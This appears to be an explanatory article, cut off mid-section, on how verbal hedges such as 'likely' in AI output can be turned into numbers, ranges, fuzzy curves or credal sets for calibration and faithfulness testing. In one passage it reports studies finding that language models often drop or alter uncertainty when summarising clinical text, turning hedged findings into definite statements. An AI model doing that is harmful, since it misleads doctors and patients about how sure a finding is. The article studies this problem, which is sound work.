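# How to represent the vagueness of AI hedges: point estimates, fuzzy membership functions, probability ranges and credal sets

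## Hedges, calibration and three sources of vagueness

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "possibly", that qualifies how sure a speaker is of a claim. The term comes from George Lakoff's work in linguistics in the early 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often express doubt with a hedge instead of a number. To test whether a hedge expresses the right amount of doubt, a tester has to compare it with either the facts or the model's internal uncertainty. Both comparisons are fairly straightforward for "70%". For "likely", the tester must first decide what the word stands for. It could be one exact number, a curve that grades how well each probability fits the word, a distribution over probabilities, a range of probabilities, or a set of distributions.

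Suppose a model reads the notes on a patient with a cough and a fever and writes "likely pneumonia". One patient's outcome cannot show whether "likely" was the right word. If the patient has pneumonia, "almost certainly" might have been better, and if the patient has bronchitis, "likely" was not plainly wrong. A tester could count the pneumonia cases among a hundred such patients, but would still need to know whether to expect sixty, eighty-five or some other number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase as an example of how radiologists report, and notes that such words affect whether doctors order further tests. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that models often change the level of certainty in clinical text. Three models summarised and revised text from a set of 1,200 documents. Under ordinary prompts, all three kept the original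 level of uncertainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five of the findings they retained into definite statements.

### The point reading

The usual solution is the point reading, which treats a hedge as one exact probability. If "likely" means 0.7, the tester proceeds as if the model had written "70%". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a lookup table of this kind for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. The table gives "likely" 0.655, "very likely" 0.853 and "possible" 0.464. For "likely", one of the older studies they drew on had a mean of 0.72. Another had a range of 0.55 to 0.85, which they replaced with its midpoint, 0.70, before averaging across sources, so the table omits the range. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had already done much the same in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using a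 social-media survey of 123 people.

The motive for assigning numbers to hedges is mostly practical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures require a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Once a hedging word is converted to a number, it can serve as that score, and statistics that go back to 1950 can be applied.

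Reading a hedge as a single point has a better defence than convenience. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, assume that people keep a vague opinion vague for as long as they can, but narrow it, possibly to a single point, when a task requires that, as when a doctor must decide whether to order a scan. On this view, the point reading only does early what every reader does eventually. But readers do this narrowing when they decide, and how far they narrow depends on the task, so it does not follow that the word carried that point all along. Wallsten and Budescu also had evidence for their assumption only in particular cases.

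### Three kinds of vagueness

Wang and colleagues object that a fixed number doesn't capture the range a person means by "high confidence", perhaps 80 to 100%, or the possibility that other people mean something else by the phrase. The speaker may also have no exact probability to convey. People call all three "vague", but they are different problems.

The first source of vagueness is that hedges have blurred edges. For a single radiologist, "likely" might fit a probability of 0.75 well, 0.55 perhaps and 0.2 not at all, with no exact value at which the word stops applying. Wallsten and Budescu report that when people gave lower and upper limits for such words, the median span ran from about 0.1 for "almost certain" to over 0.5 for "possible". This vagueness comes from the word itself. A radiologist who knew from long records that exactly 72% of similar patients have pneumonia could still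 write "likely", and readers could not recover the 72% from the report.

Even if each person used hedges precisely, people would still differ in what they take them to mean. These differences are large in medicine. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) rejects expert ratings of individual hedges as a basis for assigning probabilities, because earlier studies found that experts were inconsistent with one another. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, note that patients' interpretations of words such as "rare" and "common" vary widely and differ from the European Commission's official definitions. If half of all readers take "likely" to mean 0.6 and half take it to mean 0.8, averaging hides the disagreement and gives 0.7, a value that no reader had in mind.

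The speaker may also have no exact probability in mind. Wallsten and Budescu call uncertainty precise when a person can rank the event by likelihood among a sufficiently rich set of other events. For example, a person could be asked whether pneumonia is more or less likely than a wheel of fortune stopping on red when 63% of its face is red, and then when 66% is. Someone who can answer every such question has an exact probability, whatever words they use for it. Someone who cannot answer for any percentage between 60 and 80 does not have one, and a better vocabulary would not help. Wallsten and Budescu also warn against describing this state by a probability distribution over probabilities, because a distribution is itself exact and the person has no exact distribution in mind.

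A lexicon, a list that fixes which probabilities each hedge stands for, can solve some of these problems but not all of them. At the time of the 1995 review, the US National Weather Service had one for rain. Forecasters could express 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 only as "chance", and 0.6 or 0.7 only as "likely". If everyone followed the list, each word would have sharp edges and people would no longer disagree about what it meant. But a forecaster who could not choose between 0.5 and 0.7 would still not know which word to use.

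Wallsten and Budescu classify vagueness differently. Their taxonomy has separate scales from precise to vague for three things: the event, the uncertainty about the event, and the way someone represents that uncertainty. "The noontime temperature will exceed 75°F" is a precise event, while "a warm noontime" is a vague one. Uncertainty is vague when it has no exact probability, and a representation is vague when it uses a word without sharp boundaries. The taxonomy has no scale for disagreement between people, which they discuss separately as a finding about how meanings vary. Someone testing a chatbot needs to treat that disagreement as its own category, because one model writes the word and many people read it. Such tests mostly exclude vague events, because a tester can't mark a claim right or wrong until the event is precise. "Pneumonia" is precise enough to score, but "a slow recovery"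 can't be scored until somebody sets a number of days.

In their taxonomy, the precision of the event limits the precision of the uncertainty, which in turn limits the precision of the representation. So a forecaster can sensibly announce "a good chance" of a reading above 75°F, but not a 70% chance of a "warm" noon. Likewise, a speaker who has no exact probability is being too precise if they report "70%", and interpreting that speaker's hedge as a point estimate adds the same excess precision.

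### Calibration in small numbers

Suppose the tester uses point estimates anyway. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, of all the patients to whom a radiologist gives a 30% probability of pneumonia, 30% should have it. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, not of any single forecast.

Suppose a model writes "likely pneumonia" for ten patients, eight of whom have the disease, and "possible pneumonia" for another ten, two of whom have it. The tester reads "likely" as a probability of 0.7 and "possible" as 0.4.

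A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The point for "likely" is at (0.7, 0.8), above the diagonal, so the model was underconfident when it used that word. The point for "possible" is at (0.4, 0.2), below the diagonal, so the model was overconfident there.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often each probability occurs. Here it is (10/20) × 0.1 + (10/20) × 0.2 = 0.15. A tester scoring numerical forecasts must first sort them into bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that the result depends on the choice of bins. If the forecasts are hedges instead, each word can serve as its own bin.

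The Brier score averages the squared distance between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), without grouping the forecasts. A patient rated "likely" contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they have pneumonia and 0.7² = 0.49 if they don't. The average over all twenty patients is 0.185, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 0.9.

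AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For example, ten true claims and ten false ones make 100 true-false pairs. If the true claim's hedge expresses more confidence in 64 pairs, the hedges tie in 32, and the false claim's hedge expresses more confidence in 4, then AUROC is 0.80, because each tie counts as half a win.

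The same twenty patients give quite different results under different readings:

| Reading of the hedges | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" 0.7, "possible" 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.80 |
| "likely" 0.655, "possible" 0.464 | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.80 |
| "likely" 0.8, "possible" 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for every patient, hedges ignored | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model's wording is the same in the top three rows. It looks worse calibrated with the values from the lookup table of Duan and colleagues, in the second row, than with the round numbers, and perfectly calibrated with values fitted to its own record. AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the hedges. The same thing happens with real models. When Tian and colleagues replaced the survey values with the hit rate of each phrase on held-out questions, the ECE of GPT-4 on a set of science exam questions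 fell from 0.148 to 0.028. An ECE computed from hedges therefore depends on both the model and the tester's lookup table. A reader who accepted any value in the older spread of 0.55 to 0.85 would find no fault with "likely" in the invented record, since 0.8 lies within that range.

The bottom row shows that a forecaster who gives every patient the overall rate is calibrated but useless. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the similar example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. They put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, but a model in that range can still lose many correct answers when it withholds doubtful ones. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way discarded 52% of the correct answers.

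### Faithfulness

All of these measures compare the hedge with the facts, whereas faithfulness compares it with the model's internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithfulness using two numbers for each claim. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording, which in practice another language model estimates. Confidence is the share of answers that do not contradict the claim when the model is given the question again, 20 times in the paper's experiments. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

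*MetaFaith* (2025) uses the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one claim about his profession and one about his birth year. Suppose the judge scores the wording at 1.0 for the profession and 0.5 for the year. If the repeated answers never contradict the profession and contradict the year in 2 cases out of 20, the model's confidence is 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are then 0 and 0.4, because the model hedged the year more than its own answers warranted, and faithfulness is one minus the average gap, or 0.8.

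Faithfulness and calibration can conflict. Suppose a model gives the same diagnosis 19 times out of 20, in a class of cases where that diagnosis is right 60% of the time. "Almost certainly" would be faithful to the model's confidence but badly calibrated, while "likely" would be about right on the facts but would misreport that confidence. Yona and colleagues make this argument with a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Forcing it to hedge them would improve its calibration but make it less truthful about its own confidence. They favour faithfulness partly because it only requires a model to track its confidence in its answers, not which of them are true. In their 2026 paper, they compare this with a doctor, whom patients trust for separating diagnoses from hunches and not for knowing everything.

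The standard measure of faithfulness still treats hedges as point estimates. The judge turns each hedge into one number, so the problems of blurred boundaries and differences between readers remain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) builds a similar mapping into training, but starts from the model's confidence. It assigns each hedge to a confidence bin, following a meta-analysis of how people read the words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used the model's own usage instead of human readings. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they computed the average confidence behind each hedge, then checked whether that average held for new answers. It was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on others. The confidence behind a model's "likely"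 can therefore change from task to task, much as the word's meaning varies between people.

The confidence behind a hedge is also hard to determine. A language model computes exact probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next word. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) caution in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, the chance of disease that a doctor estimates before a test. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated internal confidence from a model's hidden states, from its word probabilities and from repeated sampling. For the model QwQ-32B on one set of expert questions, the averages were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively. The methods may be poor, or the model may have no single internal number to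 find. We can't tell which from the different averages, because the methods measure different things and one of them needs an arbitrary rescaling to fit between 0 and 1.

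## Theory: four ways to represent what "likely" means

A lookup table gives "likely" one number. Four other representations keep more of what the word conveys: a membership function, a phrase distribution, a probability range and a credal set. They come from different fields, and converting one into another usually requires an extra assumption. This assumption is easy to miss because the same curve can stand for several of these representations.

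One hypothetical doctor illustrates all four representations. When she writes "likely pneumonia", the word fits fully if the probability of pneumonia, p, is from 0.65 to 0.80. Outside that range, the fit falls linearly, reaching zero at 0.50 and 0.95, so the graph of fit against p is a trapezoid.

### The membership function

Curves of this kind come from fuzzy set theory. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed sets that contain things to a degree between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", he gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2 and 100 a degree of 0.95. The function that assigns these degrees is the membership function. For a hedge, it assigns a degree to each probability. The degree to which the doctor's "likely" fits p is:

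- 0 below 0.50
- (p − 0.50) / 0.15 from 0.50 to 0.65
- 1 from 0.65 to 0.80
- (0.95 − p) / 0.15 from 0.80 to 0.95
- 0 above 0.95

So "likely" fits a probability of 0.60 to degree 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67.

An alpha-cut turns the curve into an ordinary set by keeping every probability that fits "likely" to at least a chosen degree. For a degree of 0.5, the lower end is where (p − 0.50)/0.15 equals 0.5, which is 0.575. The same calculation on the falling side of the curve gives an upper end of 0.875. A cut at degree 1 keeps only 0.65 to 0.80.

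Zadeh also gave rules for combining degrees. The degree of "not likely" is 1 minus the degree of "likely", so at p = 0.60, where "likely" fits to degree 0.67, "not likely" fits to degree 0.33. Joining two terms with "and" gives the smaller of their degrees, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

A membership function describes a word's blurred boundaries. Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature", and a degree of 0.67 is not a 67% chance. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, explain the difference by whether more information would remove the doubt. Doubt about a coin toss ends when the coin lands, but a man with thinning hair remains a borderline case of baldness even after someone counts his hairs. Likewise, even if a doctor knows that p is exactly 0.60, "likely" still only partly fits.

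### Trapezoids in an expert system

AI researchers adopted such curves in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that chain together if-then rules taken from human specialists. The rules needed degrees of certainty, and specialists disliked giving numbers. Bonissone and Decker (2013), two General Electric researchers, complained in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* that existing methods forced experts into "fake precision". The paper dates from the mid-1980s, and 2013 is the year of its online edition. Bonissone and Decker let the expert choose a phrase and stored it as four numbers: the two ends of the flat top, then the widths of the left and right slopes. In this notation the doctor's "likely" is (0.65, 0.80, 0.15, 0.15).

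The numbers for most phrases are adapted from a 1982 psychology experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom. Each trapezoid's flat top covers the middle half of people's answers, and its slopes extend to the middle 80%. This is questionable because it represents disagreement between people as vagueness. If ten people each used "likely" for a different exact value, the method would still produce a trapezoid with sloping sides, even though none of them used the word vaguely.

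The meaning of "likely" also depended on the size of the vocabulary. In their five-phrase list, "likely" fully fitted probabilities from 0.75 to 1, since it had to cover everything between "maybe" and "certain". In their thirteen-phrase list, which also had "meaningful chance", "high chance" and "most likely", it fully fitted only those from 0.53 to 0.69, a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

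Expert systems also had to combine uncertain facts, as when a rule applies only if the patient has both a fever and a cough. Bonissone and Decker compared nine formulas for "and" by applying each one to every pair of phrases and rounding the result to the nearest phrase on the list. With only five phrases, the rounding removed the finer differences between formulas, leaving three groups whose members gave identical results. An example they adapted from Zadeh illustrates a typical formula from each group. If 30% of students are engineers and 80% are male, the share who are both is at least 10% (0.3 + 0.8 − 1), at most 30% (the smaller of the two), and 24% (0.3 × 0.8) if sex and subject are independent.

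### The curve as a likelihood

Lawry, González-Rodríguez and Tang (2009), in *Imprecise Probabilities from Imprecise Descriptions of Real Numbers*, complain that fuzzy set theory does not clearly explain what makes a membership degree correct, because it does not tie the degrees to anything that people do. If they are right, the theory gives no clear reason to say that a probability of 0.60 is "likely" to degree 0.67 rather than 0.6.

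The likelihood reading treats each height as a likelihood, which in statistics is how probable an observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. Here the observation is that the doctor wrote "likely", and the hypotheses are the possible values of p. A height of 0.67 at p = 0.60 means that she would write the word two-thirds as often there as at p = 0.70. A researcher could check this by giving her many cases and counting. In a similar experiment, Hersh and Caramazza asked 19 students whether phrases such as "small" applied to each of 12 squares, and used the share of yes answers as the degree of membership. Cattaneo, in *The Likelihood Interpretation of Fuzzy Data*, calls the likelihood reading "probably the oldest interpretation of fuzzy sets".

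A reader can now work backwards from the word to p with Bayes' rule. The reader multiplies the curve by a prior, which is how plausible each value of p was before the doctor wrote anything, and rescales the result so that the area under it is 1. With a flat prior, only the rescaling is left to do:

1. The area under the flat top is 0.15, and each sloping side adds a triangle of ½ × 0.15 × 1 = 0.075. The total is 0.30, so the reader divides every height by 0.30.
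2. The curve is symmetrical about 0.725, so the mean is 0.725.
3. At 0.85 the original curve has a height of 0.67. The triangle to the right of that point has an area of ½ × 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.033, and 0.033/0.30 is about 0.11. The chance that p exceeds 0.85 is therefore 11%.

These results depend on the flat prior. Suppose the reader thinks low values of p are more common, and uses a prior that falls in a straight line from its highest value at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. The mean then drops to 0.69 and the chance that p exceeds 0.85 drops to 5%, even though the doctor uses the word in the same way. In *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory*, Cattaneo warns that the connection between likelihood and probability can mislead. This can easily happen when a reader forgets the prior.

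### The phrase distribution

The rescaling produces a phrase distribution, a probability distribution over the values that "likely" might stand for. A researcher can also build one directly from many people's answers, so it is the natural way to record disagreement. Fleiner and Vennekens (2025), in *Methods to Effectively Communicate Verbal Probability Expressions in Human-AI Teams*, fitted a bell curve to each of several phrases from data on how people use them. They also recommend a "roulette" method, in which a person stacks counters in columns that each represent a band of probability, and the stacks form the distribution. This distribution can have two peaks, so it can show that readers are split between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas a trapezoid would also cover the values in between.

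For a single patient, though, a phrase distribution leads to the same conclusion as a point estimate. The probability of pneumonia is the average of p over the distribution, 0.725, and the spread has no effect. The spread matters only when several claims share the same unknown value. If one p applies separately to each of two patients, the probability that both have pneumonia is the average of p squared, 0.535, whereas squaring the point estimate gives 0.526. This difference is small, but it grows with the number of patients.

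Nor can a phrase distribution represent a doctor who has no exact probability in mind, as Wallsten and Budescu warned.

### What else the speaker could have written

How readily someone writes "likely" depends on the other words available. At p = 0.93 "likely" may well be true, but "almost certain" tells the reader more. The rational speech act model, which researchers introduced in 2012, is a mathematical treatment of this choice. It follows the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers try to be informative. As Fleiner and Vennekens set it out, the model has three steps:

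1. A literal listener takes the word at face value. The listener rules out every p of which the word is false and keeps the prior for the rest.
2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the true p, raised to a power α. A higher α means a stronger preference for informative words.
3. A more sophisticated listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

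The third step applies the likelihood reading again, but the model derives the curve from the speaker's options instead of taking it from a survey.

Suppose a speaker has only two phrases: "likely", which is true when p is above 0.5, and "almost certain", which is true when p is above 0.9. With a flat prior, the literal listener spreads belief evenly over the values that make the phrase true, so the density is 2 after "likely" and 10 after "almost certain". If p is 0.95 and α is 1, the speaker writes "likely" with probability 2/(2 + 10), or one time in six. If p is 0.70, only "likely" is true, so the speaker always writes it. On hearing "likely", the literal listener puts the chance that p is above 0.9 at 20%, while the sophisticated listener puts it at (0.1 × 1/6)/(0.4 + 0.1 × 1/6), or 4%.

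This complicates the likelihood reading, because the upper slope of the doctor's curve might show where "likely" stops being true, or only where she starts to prefer a stronger phrase. Asking her how well the word fits 0.93 may produce a different curve from asking which word she would write at 0.93. Fleiner and Vennekens also note that the model requires both sides to know the full list of possible phrases, and that most of its published applications are toy cases.

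PRACMA, a German dialogue system, used much the same reasoning in the 1990s. In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, Kipper and Jameson (1994) ran two experiments to find the membership functions that German speakers give to 12 adverb phrases and 17 forms of modal verbs. These expressions fell largely into three fairly uniform classes, and the curves became part of PRACMA's vocabulary. To choose or interpret a hedge, the system also took account of what the listener already expected, what the speaker wanted from the conversation, and which other expressions the speaker could have used. The same "likely" could therefore lead to different conclusions in different conversations.

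### Ranges and credal sets

A probability range gives a lower and an upper value without ranking the values between them. Many lexicons are lists of such ranges. The European Food Safety Authority's scheme, which Fleiner and Vennekens reproduce, assigns 66–90% to "likely" and 90–95% to "very likely". Experts who cannot give any probability may report "inconclusive", which has a range of 0–100% and so rules nothing out (the vacuous forecast).

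The doctor's curve yields a range once someone picks an alpha-cut, but the curve doesn't determine which one to pick. The cut at degree 1 gives 0.65 to 0.80, and the cut at 0.5 gives 0.575 to 0.875. Both ranges lose detail. The wider one treats 0.60 and 0.70 alike, although 0.70 fits better. The narrower one excludes 0.60, which partly fits, just as it excludes 0.45, which doesn't fit at all.

Ranges better suit a speaker who has no exact probability. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a black ball is 0.3. The probability of drawing a blue ball could be anything from 0 to 0.7, and the evidence favors no particular value in that range. Some philosophers think a person may adopt any number in the range. Others, including Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, think the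 belief itself should cover the whole range.

Levi called the urn kind of probability "indeterminate" and distinguished it from "imprecise" probability, which looks the same from outside but has an exact value that the person hasn't worked out. (Most writers now use "imprecise probability" for both.) Lyon illustrates the imprecise kind with a person who has five seconds to estimate the chance of exactly 425 heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses. The person may even know the formula, but will probably settle for "less than 1%". Lyon compares the imprecise kind to weighing a marble on a poor scale and the indeterminate kind to weighing a cloud, which has no exact boundary, so a better scale would not help. The internal confidence of a model such as QwQ-32B could be of either kind.

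A credal set represents the indeterminate kind in full. It contains every probability distribution the speaker regards as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. A claim's probability range runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Suppose the doctor's committee members give pneumonia probabilities from 0.65 to 0.80, and a test comes back positive. If that result is four times as probable with pneumonia as without it, the member at 0.65 moves to 0.88 and the member at 0.80 moves to 0.94.

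For one yes-or-no claim, a credal set with no gaps is equivalent to a range, because a single number determines each probability function in the set. With three or more possibilities, a credal set can also record how their probabilities are related, which separate ranges can lose. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of pneumonia between 0.6 and 0.9 and is sure that bacterial pneumonia is twice as probable as viral. The separate ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 for bacterial, 0.2 to 0.3 for viral and 0.1 to 0.4 for no pneumonia. But these ranges also allow 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which breaks the two-to-one ratio. For this reason, the encyclopedia warns that ranges only summarize a credal set.

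### From a vague word to a credal set

A reader can get a credal set from the doctor's trapezoid without a prior by treating the curve as a possibility function, which gives the degree to which each value of p remains possible. Possibility is measured by the height of the curve rather than the area under it, which would measure probability. The upper bound on the probability that p lies in some region is the curve's highest point inside that region, and the lower bound is 1 minus its highest point outside.

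For the region above 0.85, the curve is highest at the left-hand edge, where it reaches 0.67, so the upper bound is 0.67. Outside the region it reaches 1, so the lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0. The chance that p exceeds 0.85 is therefore between 0 and 67%. The credal set contains every distribution over p that respects such bounds for all regions, including the phrase distribution with the flat prior.

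The probability of pneumonia depends on which of these distributions is right. The lowest probability is 0.575, the mean when p is spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.65. The highest is 0.875, the mean when p is spread evenly from 0.80 to 0.95. This second distribution also produces the 67%, because 0.10/0.15 of its weight is above 0.85. So "likely" means that the probability of pneumonia is between 0.575 and 0.875. These bounds are also the ends of the 0.5 alpha-cut, but only because the sides of the trapezoid are straight.

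Lawry and colleagues justify treating the height of a curve as an upper probability by deriving the rule from an account of how people use words. Every label has prototypes, which are values that it certainly fits. For the doctor's "likely", these run from 0.65 to 0.80. The label is also appropriate for values close enough to a prototype, but language users only partly know how close is close enough. They behave as if a clear line existed, whether or not one does. Suppose the reader thinks that the permitted distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.15. A value of 0.60 lies 0.05 from the nearest prototype, so "likely" is appropriate there if the permitted distance is at least 0.05. The chance of that is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. Repeating this calculation for every value reproduces the trapezoid, and each degree is the probability that the word is appropriate for that value.

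If the permitted distance is t, a reader who sees "likely" learns only that p lies in the interval from 0.65 − t to 0.80 + t. Since t averages 0.075, the interval's ends average 0.575 and 0.875. The interval extends above 0.85 only if t exceeds 0.05, which has a probability of 67%, and it never lies entirely above 0.85. These are the same bounds as before. Lawry and colleagues prove that the bounds always match for descriptions without "not".

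Lawry and colleagues also offer a single distribution for a reader who has a prior and wants one answer. For each t, the reader restricts the prior to the interval, then averages the results over t. With a flat prior, this gives a 9% chance that p exceeds 0.85, compared with 11% under the likelihood reading. The results differ because this method leaves the probabilities of t unchanged, while the likelihood reading also treats the word as evidence about the speaker. Someone who uses "likely" generously will write it more often, so seeing the word makes a large t more probable.

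| How the reader takes "likely" | Probability of pneumonia | Chance that p exceeds 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Point reading at 0.725 | 0.725 | 0% |
| Likelihood, flat prior | 0.725 | 11% |
| Likelihood, prior that favours low values | 0.69 | 5% |
| Average over distances (Lawry and colleagues), flat prior | 0.725 | 9% |
| Possibility function | 0.575 to 0.875 | 0 to 67% |
| Range from the 0.5 alpha-cut | 0.575 to 0.875 | 0 to 100% |

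Every row starts from the same trapezoid, but some rows add a prior that the doctor never supplied, which narrows the answer. Without a prior, the bounds are too wide for many decisions, so a reader with good reason to trust one should use it. But a tester who reports 11% as the meaning of "likely" is also including an assumption about the patients.

### Are exact degrees falsely precise?

It seems odd to describe a vague word with an exact curve. The doctor could hardly defend a degree of 0.67 over 0.65. Hersh and Caramazza reply that an exact function does not make the concept exact, but this doesn't settle which exact function to use.

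Fuzzy set theorists have responded by making the degrees themselves imprecise. An interval-valued fuzzy set gives each probability a range of degrees, and a type-2 fuzzy set gives it a fuzzy set of degrees. In an early example from Zadeh, cited by Hersh and Caramazza, Tom is agile to a "medium" degree and Bob to a "high" one, and each of those words is a fuzzy set over the numbers from 0 to 1. But the same problem recurs, because the new intervals and curves are exact too.

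A rough curve is good enough for bounding the probability of pneumonia, because its false precision has little effect on the bounds. Suppose the doctor cannot say whether the fit reaches zero at 0.48 or 0.52 on the low side, or at 0.93 or 0.97 on the high side. The degree of fit at 0.60 could then be anything from 0.62 to 0.71, but the lower bound on the probability would vary only from 0.565 to 0.585, and the upper bound only from 0.865 to 0.885.

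Ranges are open to the same complaint. Lyon points out that a belief about tomorrow's rain does not include 0.70 and abruptly exclude 0.69. He proposes a fuzzy credal set, in which each probability function belongs to the set to some degree, and draws his own belief about rain as a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8. He concedes that his evidence can't separate this curve from slightly different ones, but argues that all these representations are imperfect models and the curve is less wrong than a number or a range. He also reports the philosopher Patrick Maher's opposing view that a single number is simpler and likely to be more fruitful. The choice depends on what the tester wants to measure. A single number is enough for ranking answers by confidence, but it can't show whether a reader's interpretation falls within the normal use of a word.

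### Compound phrases and "very"

Zadeh's rules calculate the degree of a compound phrase from the degrees of its parts. The philosophers Kit Fine, in 1975, and Dorothy Edgington, in 1997, argued that this cannot work, because the result also depends on how the parts are related. At p = 0.575, "likely" and "not likely" both fit to degree 0.5. Zadeh's rule for "and" takes the smaller degree, so "likely and not likely" also gets 0.5, although a contradiction should get 0. Bonissone and Decker's lowest formula correctly gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, but it also gives 0 to "likely and likely", which should get 0.5. The parts have degrees 0.5 and 0.5 in both phrases, so no formula that uses only those degrees can give both answers.

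Edgington's remedy was to combine degrees as probabilities combine, so that the degree of "A and B" depends on the degree of B given A. Lawry and colleagues' model does this. Once the permitted distance is fixed, exactly one of "likely" and "not likely" is appropriate, so "likely and not likely" gets degree 0. For phrases without "not", the smaller-degree and larger-degree rules follow from the model. In separate work on borderline cases, Lawry finds that Zadeh's rules hold fully if the underlying logic has a third truth value for such cases. They hold only in part under classical logic or under the supervaluationist approach that Fine favoured, which counts a sentence as true if it is true however its vague words are made precise. The choice of rules affects combined hedges such as "possible but unlikely", but not "likely" on its own.

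The standard rule for "very", which Zadeh proposed later, does worse. It squares each degree of membership. A degree of 1 stays at 1, so "very likely" would fit probabilities from 0.65 to 0.80 fully, just as "likely" does. At 0.90, the degree would drop from 0.33 for "likely" to 0.11 for "very likely". A 90% chance of pneumonia would then be a poorer example of "very likely" than of "likely", which is absurd. In the lookup table of Duan and colleagues, by contrast, adding "very" raises the value by about 0.2.

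Hersh and Caramazza's experiment with squares also counts against the rule. If "very" squared the degrees, each added "very" would make the sides of the curve steeper, but the slopes for "small", "very small" and "very very small" were about equal. Sliding the whole curve along the scale fitted the group's answers slightly better than raising the degrees to a power, with an average error of 0.061 against 0.074. Sliding is more sensible for "likely" too, although it needs a limit. If the doctor's curve moves up by 0.15, the flat top runs from 0.80 to 0.95 and the upper slope ends at 1.10, which is not a probability. Bonissone and Decker gave every phrase its own four numbers, which is probably the best solution for a short list of hedges. The failure of the squaring rule is a reason to measure "very likely" separately, but it doesn't undermine the curve for "likely".

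### A word or a belief?

A different objection to credal sets is that they describe beliefs rather than words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them as models of belief, and the urn example involves no vague language. Two doctors may both write "likely pneumonia" when one puts the probability at exactly 0.72 and the other can only narrow it to a set of values from 0.65 to 0.80.

Lyon's account of testimony offers a partial reply. If a friend says that someone is tall, and you know nothing else about the person's height, your belief about whether they are between 6 feet and 6 feet 1 inch should be vague. This relies on the principle that a belief should be as vague as the evidence for it, which Lyon assumes without argument. If the principle is right, a credal set is a reasonable description of what "likely" entitles a reader to believe. The bounds of 0.575 and 0.875 would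 then describe the reader's belief, and they would be the same whether "likely" came from the doctor who knew the exact probability or the colleague who did not.

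## Experiments that measure what probability words mean to people

The doctor's trapezoid for "likely" is a made-up example, and people's actual use of probability words might not fit curves like it. This is hard to test because people asked to rate how well "likely" fits a probability of 0.60 will give a number even if it means nothing. Lawry and colleagues complained that fuzzy set theory does not connect its degrees of membership to anything people do. Starting in the 1980s, psychologists including Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu tried to make that connection by asking people for comparisons as well as ratings.

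### Building a curve from comparisons

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people a phrase such as "likely" with two spinners, discs divided into colored sectors. The size of a sector showed the probability that a pointer would land on it, so participants didn't have to read or write numbers. They judged which of the two probabilities the phrase described better, and by how much.

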